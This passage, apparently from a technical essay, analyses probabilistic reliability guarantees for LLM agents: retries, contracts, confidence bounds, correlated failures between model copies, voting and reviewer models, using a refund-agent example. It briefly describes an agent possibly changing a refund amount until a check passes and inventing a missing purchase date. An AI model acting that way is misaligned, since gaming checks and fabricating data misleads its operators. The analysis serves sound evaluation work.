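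Hampus and Nyberg also list machine learning and rounding errors among the sources of probability in real systems. Rounding on a model server is a doubtful example, because most servers round identically whenever the same batch recurs. A provider could use its logs to estimate how often each load occurs and then average over batches too. That would usually give a higher figure, but the figure would hold only while traffic patterns stayed the same, and customers could not check it. With batch-invariant kernels on fixed hardware and software, the promise reduces to P_s ≥ p.

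### Every request, or requests on average

The mixed formula applies to each request separately. Suppliers more often quote an average over many requests, and the same average can describe very different agents. A failure rate of 1% may mean that every request fails 1% of the time, or that one request in 100 always fails.

Let q(x) be the chance that one attempt at request x fails. If a reliable check catches each failure and the software retries with a fresh seed, all n attempts fail with probability q(x)ⁿ. The table compares three agents that each fail on 1% of first attempts.

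| Source of the 1% failure rate | Still failing after two attempts | After three |
|---|---|---|
| Every request fails 1% of the time | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 2% of requests fail half the time | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| 1% of requests always fail | 1% | 1% |

Retrying nearly eliminates failures for the first agent but doesn't reduce them for the third. The shop can find out which kind of agent it has by sending each test request twice. In 10,000 pairs, both attempts should fail about once for the first agent, 50 times for the second and 100 times for the third. A real agent is probably a mixture, like the models in Larsen's refusal tests.

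Customers can retry as well. If every improper refund request has a 1% chance of success, a customer who sends the same request 100 times has a 63% chance of being paid at least once. The agent that always fails on a few requests is safer against this customer, because the customer would have to find a wording that works.

An average can also hide a group of people the agent always fails. If 1% of customers write in Welsh and the agent misreads all their messages but no one else's, the shop can truthfully advertise 99% accuracy. A contract can prevent this by setting a minimum accuracy for each group, but the shop then has to test each group separately.

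### When the assumption rarely holds

Suppose 10% of requests are outside the policy, and the agent wrongly pays half of them. In the rule "if the request is outside the policy, the agent refuses", the assumption A is that the request is outside the policy, and the guarantee G is that the agent refuses. The rule holds in 95% of all runs because it cannot be broken in the 90% where A is false, but the agent refuses in only half of the runs where A is true.

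The two figures are the probability of an implication and a conditional probability:

P(A ⇒ G) = 1 − P(A) × (1 − P(G | A))

Here P(A) = 0.1 and P(G | A) = 0.5, so P(A ⇒ G) = 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If A held in only 1% of runs, P(A ⇒ G) would be 0.99 even for an agent that broke the rule whenever A held. To guarantee a conditional probability P(G | A) of 0.99 when A holds in 10% of runs, the shop would need P(A ⇒ G) to be 0.999.

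*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) uses the implication. It describes a tool that checks systems with machine-learned parts, such as a car that brakes automatically. A run satisfies the contract if A ⇒ G is true of it, and the probability of satisfying the contract is the total probability of all such runs. This figure suits a shop that wants to know what share of all its messages end in an improper refund. An auditor who asks whether the agent follows the refund policy needs the conditional figure, as does anyone who expects the share of improper requests to rise. The mixed formula also gives a conditional promise, since it covers only requests that satisfy A.

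Vin and colleagues use conditional probabilities when they divide runs into two groups. If a contract holds with probability p₁ when A₁ is true and p₂ when A₁ is false, its overall probability is

p₁ × P(A₁) + p₂ × (1 − P(A₁))

In their braking example, they prove that the distance estimate is accurate whenever the radar and laser sensors meet their manufacturers' stated conditions, and they test only the remaining cases. The shop could do the same if fixed software handled 90% of its messages and someone had proved that software correct. If the model handled the rest correctly at least 95% of the time, the overall figure would be at least 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.995. The shop could then run all its tests on the 10% of messages that reach the model, though customers in that group would still face a failure rate of up to 5%.

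### A contract around one model call

*A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) applies Meyer's design by contract to each call to a language model. A programmer writes the precondition and postcondition as small checks on structured data. The software checks the input, calls the model and checks the output. If a check fails, the software tries again, up to a set limit. Each new prompt includes the error messages from all earlier attempts, so that the model doesn't repeat those errors.

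The figures for independent retries do not apply here, because each new attempt has a different prompt. An error message such as "the amount exceeds the order total" may help the model correct a request that would otherwise fail every time. It may also lead the model to change the amount until the check passes, whether or not the new amount is right.

The software can use the model to repair the input as well, for example by filling in a missing field. This is risky for the shop because if a customer leaves out the purchase date and the model supplies a plausible one, the precondition check passes even though the date may be false.

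When all attempts fail, the programmer can return either the model's raw output or a safe default. Leoveanu-Condrei presents this as a way to keep the system running. The choice matters to a client that relies on the postcondition, because the raw output may be the refund that failed the check. A safe default would be to pass the claim to an employee.

Leoveanu-Condrei treats each call as a success or a failure and estimates the success probability as the share of N independent runs in which every check passes. To simplify reporting, he also groups related checks and multiplies the groups' success rates, though he acknowledges that the groups may not be independent. If two groups each pass 90% of the time, the product is 81%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 80% to 90%. Counting the runs in which every check passed avoids this error.

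His paper treats two agents as equivalent under a contract if both satisfy it, though they may differ in success probability, cost and ability to meet harder conditions. The shop could use this to compare a cheap model with an expensive one, but it would have to measure the success rates itself because the paper reports none.

### Contracts for a whole session

An agent that takes many steps has many chances to break a rule, and some lapses matter much more than others. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) therefore separates hard rules from soft ones. Breaking a hard rule, such as a spending limit, even once breaches the contract. An agent may briefly break a soft rule, such as keeping a professional tone, if it recovers soon enough.

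Let H(t) and S(t) be the shares of hard and soft rules that the agent keeps at step t of a session that runs from step 0 to step T. The agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies the contract if two conditions hold, given that the preconditions are true at the start:

- **Hard rules:** with probability at least p, H(t) = 1 at every step.
- **Soft rules:** with probability at least p, whenever S(t) is below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ by step t + k, and before the session ends.

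Here, p is a probability, δ is the share of soft rules that the agent may break without needing to recover, and k is the number of steps it has to recover.

Suppose the refund agent has five soft rules, with δ = 0.2 and k = 2. It may break one rule at any time, because S(t) is then 0.8. If S(t) runs 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8, the agent drops below the limit at the second step and recovers two steps later, the longest delay that k = 2 allows. The same session would fail with k = 1.

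The soft condition is weaker than it may look. With k = 1, an agent could be rude in every second message and still satisfy it, as long as the last message was polite. It also gives every rule equal weight, so a missing greeting and an insult each use up the same share of δ.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) warn in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that later descriptions sometimes misreport the soft condition as a rule that S(t) must never fall more than δ below 1. That rule has no probability or recovery window, and the session above would break it even with k = 2.

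Bhardwaj's probability is conditional on the preconditions holding. It covers whatever varies between sessions, but the definition does not separate the effects of seeds from those of batches or specify which tasks the agent will receive. Anyone who quotes a value of p has to supply those details.

Bhardwaj also calculates how much recovery helps. An agent that keeps the rules at each step with an independent probability of 0.99 has a 36.6% chance of getting through 100 steps without a lapse. If it recovers from 95% of its lapses, the chance that no lapse goes uncorrected is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.95. He describes this as turning exponential decay into linear decay, but only his lower bound is linear. Under the same assumptions, the exact chance is 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or 95.1%, which still falls exponentially with session length, but more slowly. The 36.6% and 95.1% are also not directly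 comparable, because the first is the chance of no lapses and the second is the chance of no uncorrected lapses. Recovery would not help with a hard rule such as a payment limit, because a payment above the limit has already breached the contract.

### What 1,980 sessions measured

Bhardwaj tested the framework in four experiments. All of them used the same contract for a financial adviser and the same ten tasks, with three runs of each task per condition. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies and was also one of the models tested. In the contracted sessions, the agent received the rules, and software monitored its replies and could prompt it once per turn to correct a reply that broke a soft rule. In the other sessions, the agent received only a description of its job.

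| Sessions | Models | What varied | Selected results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 420 | 7 | With or without the contract, six turns | Hard rules kept: 97.3% with, 96.1% without. Soft rules kept: 82.9% with, 98.2% without |
| 240 | 4 | The same, with twelve turns | Soft violations per session: 15.9 with, 0.3 without |
| 720 | 4 | A hostile or conflicting message on the third turn | With the contract, every model kept at least 91.1% of hard rules afterwards under each type of attack |
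| 600 | 4 | Parts of the contract removed | Soft rules kept: the same with and without the recovery step |

The agents scored much worse on soft rules when they had a contract. Bhardwaj calls this a "transparency effect" and argues that the contract reveals violations that would otherwise go unnoticed. But he also reports that the same evaluator scored the sessions without a contract against the same rules and found almost no violations. Either the scoring was the same and telling the agents the soft rules made them break those rules more often, or the scoring differed and the comparison doesn't show what the contract revealed.

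The violations were also very regular. The averages imply that there were six soft rules and that GPT-5.2 broke about one of them on every turn. This pattern would appear if the agents nearly always broke one particular rule, or if the judge nearly always marked one particular rule as broken.

Bhardwaj says that in the last experiment each version of the contract had its own sessions, and that the software scored the corrected reply whenever recovery took place. Yet for all four models, the average share of soft rules kept was the same to three decimal places with and without recovery. Separate sessions with sampling on would be very unlikely to match so closely. Either the versions shared sessions or the scores didn't reflect the corrections, so the experiment gives no good evidence that recovery improved the replies.

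None of the four experiments estimates p, the share of sessions with no hard violation. The table gives the average share of rules kept, which resembles availability, whereas p measures reliability. Claude Opus 4.6 kept 94.6% of hard rules on average, which corresponds to 1.93 hard violations per session. If these were spread evenly, every session breached the contract and p was zero, but if they were concentrated in a few sessions, p could have been above 0.9.

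In the first experiment, three models followed every hard rule in all 30 of their contracted sessions. Even if the sessions are independent, 30 sessions without a violation support a claim of only about 90% reliability.

### How many runs are enough

If an agent fails with probability q, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. A tester who sees no failures in 300 runs can report with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, because an agent with a higher rate would pass all 300 runs less than one time in 20. More generally, if n runs produce no failures, the tester can report with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

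Vin and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson method, which also works when some runs fail. It finds the failure rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of getting a result at least as good as the observed one.

| Runs | Failures | Failure rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 0.99% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% |

The 95% describes the method, not any particular agent. A team that uses the method on many agents will state a correct bound at least 95% of the time. Each result therefore needs both a bound and a confidence level, and a contract that gives only the bound doesn't specify how strong the evidence has to be.

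A single wrong decision cannot breach a promise of 99%, so the shop has to count failures there too. If it reviews 300 random decisions, an agent that fails exactly 1% of the time has only about a 3% chance of producing seven or more failures. Seven failures are therefore good evidence that the supplier has broken its promise, while zero failures are good evidence that it has kept it. If the review finds between one and six, neither side can prove its case at 95% confidence, and they need a larger sample or a rule agreed beforehand.

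The tester must also set the number of runs in advance. If an agent fails 1% of the time, a team that starts again after each unsuccessful set of 300 runs has about a 40% chance of getting a set with no failures within ten tries. Vin and colleagues fix the number of tests for this reason. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn about a team that watches a dashboard and "stops when the number looks good".

A sequential test lets a team stop testing early under a rule set beforehand. Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate that such a test needs roughly 58 sessions on average to decide whether an agent succeeds in 95% of sessions or only 85%. A standard formula for a fixed sample size gives 184. In the sequential test, each success counts slightly in favour of the higher rate, and each failure cancels about ten successes.

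Bhardwaj and colleagues also propose a betting method that remains valid whenever the team stops testing. A tester starts with 1 dollar and bets on success before each run, at odds that would be fair if the failure rate were exactly 1%. If the agent fails 1% of the time or more, the chance that the tester's money ever reaches 20 dollars is at most one in 20. Reaching 20 dollars is therefore evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. A tester who bets everything each time gets there after 299 successes in a row, nearly the same as the fixed test, but loses everything at the first failure. A tester who makes smaller bets needs more runs but can survive a few failures. In the paper's simulations, the method wrongly certified an agent no more than 4.71% of the time, against a limit of 5%.

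### What can make the bound wrong

A test on last month's messages measures the average failure rate for that month's mix of requests. Suppose the agent makes mistakes only on requests outside the policy, and gets 5% of those wrong. If they make up 10% of messages in June, the overall failure rate is 0.5%. If they make up 40% after Christmas, it is 2%, although the agent hasn't changed. Testing 300 different messages once each also can't show that every message has a failure rate below 1%, because that would take about 300 runs of each one.

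Bhardwaj and colleagues limit each certificate to the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents used in the test. Other software can also affect the results. In Bhardwaj's first attempts, Microsoft's default content filter blocked 40% to 60% of legitimate financial advice sessions because the contract's text contained words such as "prohibited". He switched to a less restrictive filter for the experiments, so his results would not carry over to a service that uses the default filter.

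**Dependent runs.** Three hundred runs may contain much less information than the formula assumes. If a tester runs ten prompts 30 times each and each prompt gives the same result every time, as happens at temperature zero on a batch-invariant server, there are only ten observations, and ten successes bound the failure rate at 26%. Runs from one quiet afternoon have a similar weakness, because they cannot show what happens on a busy server. The betting method tolerates some dependence, since it requires only that the agent's chance of failure, given everything that has happened so far, has not fallen below the tested rate. It still cannot make ten prompts a representative sample of customers' messages.

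**A fallible judge.** Vin and colleagues require a checking procedure never to count more successes than there were. False alarms are allowed because they only make the bound more cautious, but missed failures can make it wrong. A program that compares a refund with the 100-dollar limit can meet this requirement. A language model that judges whether a reply followed the policy generally cannot. If it misses half of all failures, 300 runs with no detected failures show only that the true failure rate is below about 2%. The shop can estimate how many failures the judge misses by having people review a random sample of the replies it passed, but the final bound must include that estimate's margin of error.

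## Combining components whose guarantees are uncertain

Many agents consist of several components, and each can fail. Suppose the shop splits its refund agent into four: a reader that turns the customer's message into a claim, a finder that fetches the order, a decider that applies the policy, and a payer that carries out the decision. The shop may know how often each one works, but a customer gets the right result only if all four work.

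### From one contract to the next

Two contracts can be chained if one component's guarantee satisfies the next one's assumption. The finder assumes it receives the right order number, and the reader guarantees to supply it. Whenever the reader's assumption holds, both guarantees hold, so the shop can treat the pair as a single component. With ordinary contracts, the shop can extend the chain to any length.

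Bhardwaj and colleagues list four conditions for chaining the contracts of agents A and B, where A passes its work to B:

- A's output has a form that B accepts.
- A's guarantee, together with any rule about the handoff, implies B's assumption.
- A's rules permit nothing that B's rules forbid.
- If A corrects a mistake, the corrected output still meets B's assumption.

These conditions are enough if every component always keeps its contract. If each keeps it only with some probability, the chain rule gives the probability that all of them do. For three components with guarantees G₁, G₂ and G₃,

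P(G₁ and G₂ and G₃) = P(G₁) × P(G₂ | G₁) × P(G₃ | G₁ and G₂)

The formula is exact, but it requires the finder's success rate on the requests that the reader got right. A supplier who tests the finder separately measures only its overall rate, p₂. If the components fail independently, the two rates are equal, and the shop can multiply p₁, p₂ and so on.

Without independence, the shop can still add up the failure rates. In the worst case, no two components fail on the same request, so for m components

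P(all succeed) ≥ max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ − (m − 1))

In the best case, the failures all fall on the same requests, and the chain is as reliable as its weakest component.

| Components | Each succeeds | Chain, if independent | Chain, at least | Chain, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.75 |

The combined success rate can be zero. If customers write equally often in four languages, and each of the four components fails on a different one, every component succeeds on 75% of requests but no request gets through all four.

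The shop can also multiply the probabilities if each supplier promises one for every permitted request, not just an average. Suppose the decider succeeds for at least 99% of seeds on any claim that meets its assumption, whatever the batch. If the reader and finder succeed, the decider receives such a claim and draws a fresh seed, so it still has at least a 99% chance of succeeding. An average doesn't guarantee this, because the claims that reach the decider may be harder than those in its supplier's test.

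Independence hardly matters when components are very reliable. To reach 99% over 20 steps, each step must succeed about 99.95% of the time, whether the shop multiplies success rates or adds failure rates. To show this with 95% confidence for all 20 steps at once, the shop would need about 12,000 runs of each step without a failure, or 240,000 in total. About 300 runs of the whole chain without a failure would support the 99% figure with the same confidence. Testing steps separately is worthwhile mainly if the shop reuses the components in several chains or needs to know which supplier is at fault.

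### Three layers for a care robot

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) design a chain of contracts for a complete agent. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents and bring water if needed, without disturbing anyone's rest. A language model writes a plan, which must then pass three layers.

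| Layer | When it checks | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes its surroundings | An authorised person made the request | The plan visits only permitted rooms, delivers water under the right conditions and breaks no policy or ethical rule |
| Operational | Once sensor data arrives, and during the task | The user layer's guarantee | The robot acts only in conditions for which it is certified, and skips any part of the plan that doesn't fit them |
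| Functional | Continuously while the robot moves | The operational layer's guarantee, including a speed limit | The robot avoids collisions, limits its force, and corrects itself or stops after a violation |

Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so the operational layer prevents that visit. In Room 18, furniture blocks the delivery point, and the functional layer reports this upwards so the system can revise the plan.

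Bensalem and colleagues argue that every design needs at least three layers, because the necessary information arrives at three different times. The robot's software can check permissions in advance, but it needs sensor data to judge a corridor and cannot rule out a collision until the robot moves. This is a good argument against relying on one early check. But the claim that three layers are necessary is partly a matter of definition, since Bensalem and colleagues count a single program that checks at all three times as three layers with hidden boundaries. The design also fits a robot better than the refund agent, which has no movement to control.

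As an example, they assume that the three layers have success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. The probability that all three succeed is then at least 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77, whether or not the layers are independent. If they are independent, it is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.787. They then suppose that the user layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later, which raises the other layers' rates to 0.94 and 0.96 on the plans that remain. The chain rule then gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857.

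They also propose a tighter lower bound, which adds the rates at which pairs of layers fail together, but this formula gives an upper bound. At 2% per pair, it comes to 0.77 + 3 × 0.02 = 0.83. The exact formula also subtracts the chance that all three layers fail together, which they set at 0.004, leaving 0.826. That chance can't exceed the 2% rate for any pair, so a valid lower bound is 0.83 − 0.02 = 0.81.

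The paper's figures of 0.826 and 0.857 cannot both be right, because both are meant to be the exact probability for the same robot. If the user and operational layers fail together 2% of the time, both succeed in 0.95 + 0.90 − 1 + 0.02 = 0.87 of runs. The operational layer's rate on approved plans is then 0.87/0.95 = 0.916, not 0.94. With consistent inputs, the chain rule also gives 0.826. The mistake doesn't affect the architecture, but it shows why a supplier should take all the rates in a certificate from the same runs.

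Bensalem and colleagues leave several problems open. Standard formulas for estimating the rates assume independent runs, but each step an agent takes depends on the text so far. Uncertainty in the estimates also builds up from layer to layer. If several layers use the same language model, one misunderstanding can make them all fail. After a model update, someone has to measure every rate again.

Ordinary contracts also guarantee nothing once an assumption fails, even slightly. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer guarantees that weaken in proportion to the violation, but this requires measuring how far apart two meanings are, and no suitable measure exists yet. Finally, the user layer checks one human's authority but not the messages that other agents send. Bensalem and colleagues suggest adding a layer that traces every instruction back to a verified person.

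### Two copies of one model

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often agents fail on the same task. In their main experiment, they ran 18,000 retail and finance missions, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Agent A handed its work to agent B, and fixed code rather than a model scored both agents. Agent A always ran Mistral Small 24B, while agent B ran one of three models, with 6,000 missions for each.

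| Agent B's model | A failed | B failed | Both failed | Both failed, as a share of missions where either did | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B (same model) | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Ministral 8B (same vendor) | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Gemma 3 12B (different vendor) | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 79.5% | 107 |

The odds ratio is the odds that B fails after A fails, divided by the odds that B fails after A succeeds. It would be 1 if the failures were independent.

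When both agents ran the same model, at least one failed in 2,418 missions, and both failed in 2,177 of those, or 90.0%. Both failed in 36.3% of all missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if agents with the same failure rates had failed independently. Some of the overlap may come from the handoff, since a bad output from A makes B's task harder. In a smaller test, the agents received each mission separately, and the overlap between two copies was still about 83%. That figure is more relevant to retries and votes, where one attempt doesn't build on another.

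Suppose two copies each fail on 10% of requests, and the overlap is 90%. If both fail with probability j, at least one fails with probability 0.2 − j, so j/(0.2 − j) = 0.9 and j is about 0.095. Both copies would then fail on about 9.5% of requests, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. An overlap of 83% gives about 9.1%.

This conversion is only illustrative, because overlap depends on how often each agent fails. When Grok 4.5 ran agent A, A failed in 1.7% of missions and B in 5.9%. B failed in all 33 missions where A did, so the overlap was the highest possible at those rates, but it was still only 29%.

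When two agents tend to fail on the same missions, a backup is less useful, but a chain that needs both to succeed is more reliable. In the same-model missions, multiplying the agents' success rates predicts that both succeed 38.1% of the time, but both actually succeeded in 59.7%. Bhardwaj and colleagues advise against multiplying the reliabilities of components that share a model. Doing so is dangerous for backups because it overstates their reliability, while for a chain of two such agents it only makes the estimate too low.

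### Does a different vendor help?

Giving agent B a different model clearly weakened the link between the two agents' failures, both in the main experiment and in two smaller ones with other arrangements. But even with Gemma, both agents failed in 33.1% of missions, compared with the 14.0% expected if their failures were independent.

Choosing the different model from another vendor had no reliable effect. The odds ratios were 131 and 107, a gap that could be chance. The overlap was higher with Gemma than with Ministral, but mainly because Ministral is weaker and failed alone in 757 missions. In one of the two smaller experiments, however, the odds ratio fell significantly with a change of vendor.

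The experiment used only one model for each condition, so it gives little guidance about vendors in general. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they have the same developer or base architecture, and that accurate models also share more errors. Upgrading both the agent and its backup may therefore make their remaining failures more alike.

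Bhardwaj and colleagues developed the contract framework and wrote both the contracts and the scoring code for their preprint. That could affect the measured failure rates, but it doesn't easily explain why failures overlap more between two copies of one model than between two different models. A stronger reason for caution is that the main models failed on more than a third of missions and ran at a temperature of 0.2, which makes two copies likely to choose the same tokens. The overlap might be lower at a higher temperature.

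### A floor from measured overlaps

Measuring how often components work together can also give a stronger guarantee than the bound that assumes nothing, which is often useless. Suppose three components each work in 60% of runs. If they are independent, all three work together in 21.6% of runs. Without assuming independence, the guaranteed minimum is zero. Suppose that, in tests, both components in every pair work in 46.5% of runs. Components 1 and 2 both work in 46.5% of runs, as do components 1 and 3, and all of these runs are among the 60% where component 1 works. The two sets must therefore overlap in at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33% of runs, and all three components work in those runs.

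Bhardwaj and colleagues extend this reasoning with a linear program, a standard method for finding the smallest or largest value of a sum whose terms must satisfy linear conditions. Four components have 16 possible patterns of success and failure, each with an unknown probability. These probabilities must sum to one and match the measured success rates of single components, pairs and, if available, triples.

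Because the rates come from a sample, the program allows a range for each, wide enough that all the ranges are right together with 95% confidence. Among the sets of 16 probabilities that fit these ranges, it finds the one for which all four components succeed together least often. If the ranges are right, the true probabilities are among those sets, so the true success rate cannot be below this minimum, which Bhardwaj and colleagues call a certified floor.

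In a test of the method on 717 missions with four copies of one model, the success rates of the single copies and the six pairs gave a floor of 24.55% for how often all four would succeed. Adding the rates for the four triples raised the floor to 41.16%. All four copies actually succeeded in 53.3% of the missions.

The program wasn't necessary in this case, because all four copies had run on the same missions. Counting the missions where all four succeeded would have given a floor of about 0.50 by the usual formula. The program is more useful when nobody has run all the components together, for example because different suppliers have tested different pairs on the same kind of request. But it doubles in size with each added component, so a chain of 20 has over a million unknowns.

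Fitting a standard statistical model of how failures overlap can overstate how often all the components work. In the three-component example, such a model estimates that all three work in 39.2% of runs, although the measured pairs are also consistent with 33%. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated a system whose true rate was 33%. The fitted model's 95% lower bound was correct only 36% of the time with 250 missions, and only 1% of the time with 2,000, because more data narrowed the estimate around the wrong number.

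### What a retry has to change

On a batch-invariant server, resending the same prompt with the same seed reproduces a failure exactly, and at temperature zero, so does resending it with a new seed. A team that moves to such a server should check its retry code, since some retries may have worked before only because the batch had changed. To get a different answer, the software has to change the prompt or the model, or use a new seed at a temperature above zero.

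Fresh sampling removes only some errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates, where each answer's error has two parts: the model's average error on that question, and the deviation of the particular draw. The deviations of different draws were almost uncorrelated, at −0.010 to +0.032, so averaging many draws nearly eliminates them. The average error remains however many times the model answers. For any one question,

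expected squared error of the mean of n draws = (average error)² + (variance of one draw)/n

Switching models often didn't remove it either. The average errors of two models on the same questions had a correlation of 0.827, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme questions. The study found that mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause of this correlation.

### Voting

In a majority vote, the shop asks three times and follows the answer that appears at least twice. Unlike a retry, this doesn't need a check that recognises failures, but it works only if the right answer is usually the most common one. The table compares agents that each decide 10% of requests wrongly when asked once. Each vote uses a fresh seed.

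| Source of the 10% failure rate | Majority of three is wrong |
|---|---|
| Every request fails 10% of the time | 2.8% |
| 20% of requests fail half the time | 10% |
| 12.5% of requests fail 80% of the time | 11.2% |
| 10% of requests always fail | 10% |

In the third row, voting makes the agent worse because it makes the agent more consistent on requests where it is usually wrong. At temperature zero on a batch-invariant server, all three votes are identical, so the shop pays for three runs and gets the same answer it would get from one.

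Combining different models may not be enough to fix this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of them, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The comparison slightly favours the single model, since a shop would have to know in advance which model is best.

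*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave 500 everyday calculation problems to five models and found less overlap in their errors. The correlation between two models' correctness ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65. Models could therefore sometimes correct one another, but only if the software can tell which answer is right.

### Reviewer agents

A reviewer reads the agent's work and looks for mistakes. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not test this directly, because agent B had its own task and wasn't asked to find A's errors. A model may recognise a mistake it would have made itself, so the 90% figure shouldn't be read as the share of errors a reviewer misses.

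A reviewer's context can affect the quality of its review. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts. All the reviews scored low on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced the work, scored 28.6%. Reviewing twice in the original session scored 21.7%, but a single review there scored 27.1%, which is not reliably different from the fresh session's score.

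Repeating a review with the same model can reveal new defects. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the findings of reviews by the same model overlapped by 52.2%, so almost half of the distinct defects in a typical pair of reviews appeared in only one of them.

Reviewers have more trouble with mistakes that real agents make. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code that coding agents had written, half of them wrong. The seven lenient reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three strict ones, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Given a correct and a wrong version of the same work, the reviewers accepted the correct one and rejected the wrong one in only 4% to 19% of cases.

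If the shop's reviewer behaved like the strict models, it would send around half of the correctly decided claims to an employee. A lenient reviewer would let most mistakes through. For the 100-dollar limit, a fixed check on the amount is better than either, because it shares no weights with the agent and fails for different reasons. The shop has no such check for whether a claim falls within the policy, so it should test the reviewer on mistakes its own agent has made. If the agent gets 10% of claims wrong and the reviewer catches nine in ten planted errors, the shop would expect 1% of claims to end in a mistake. But if the reviewer catches only two in ten of the agent's own errors, the actual figure is 8%.
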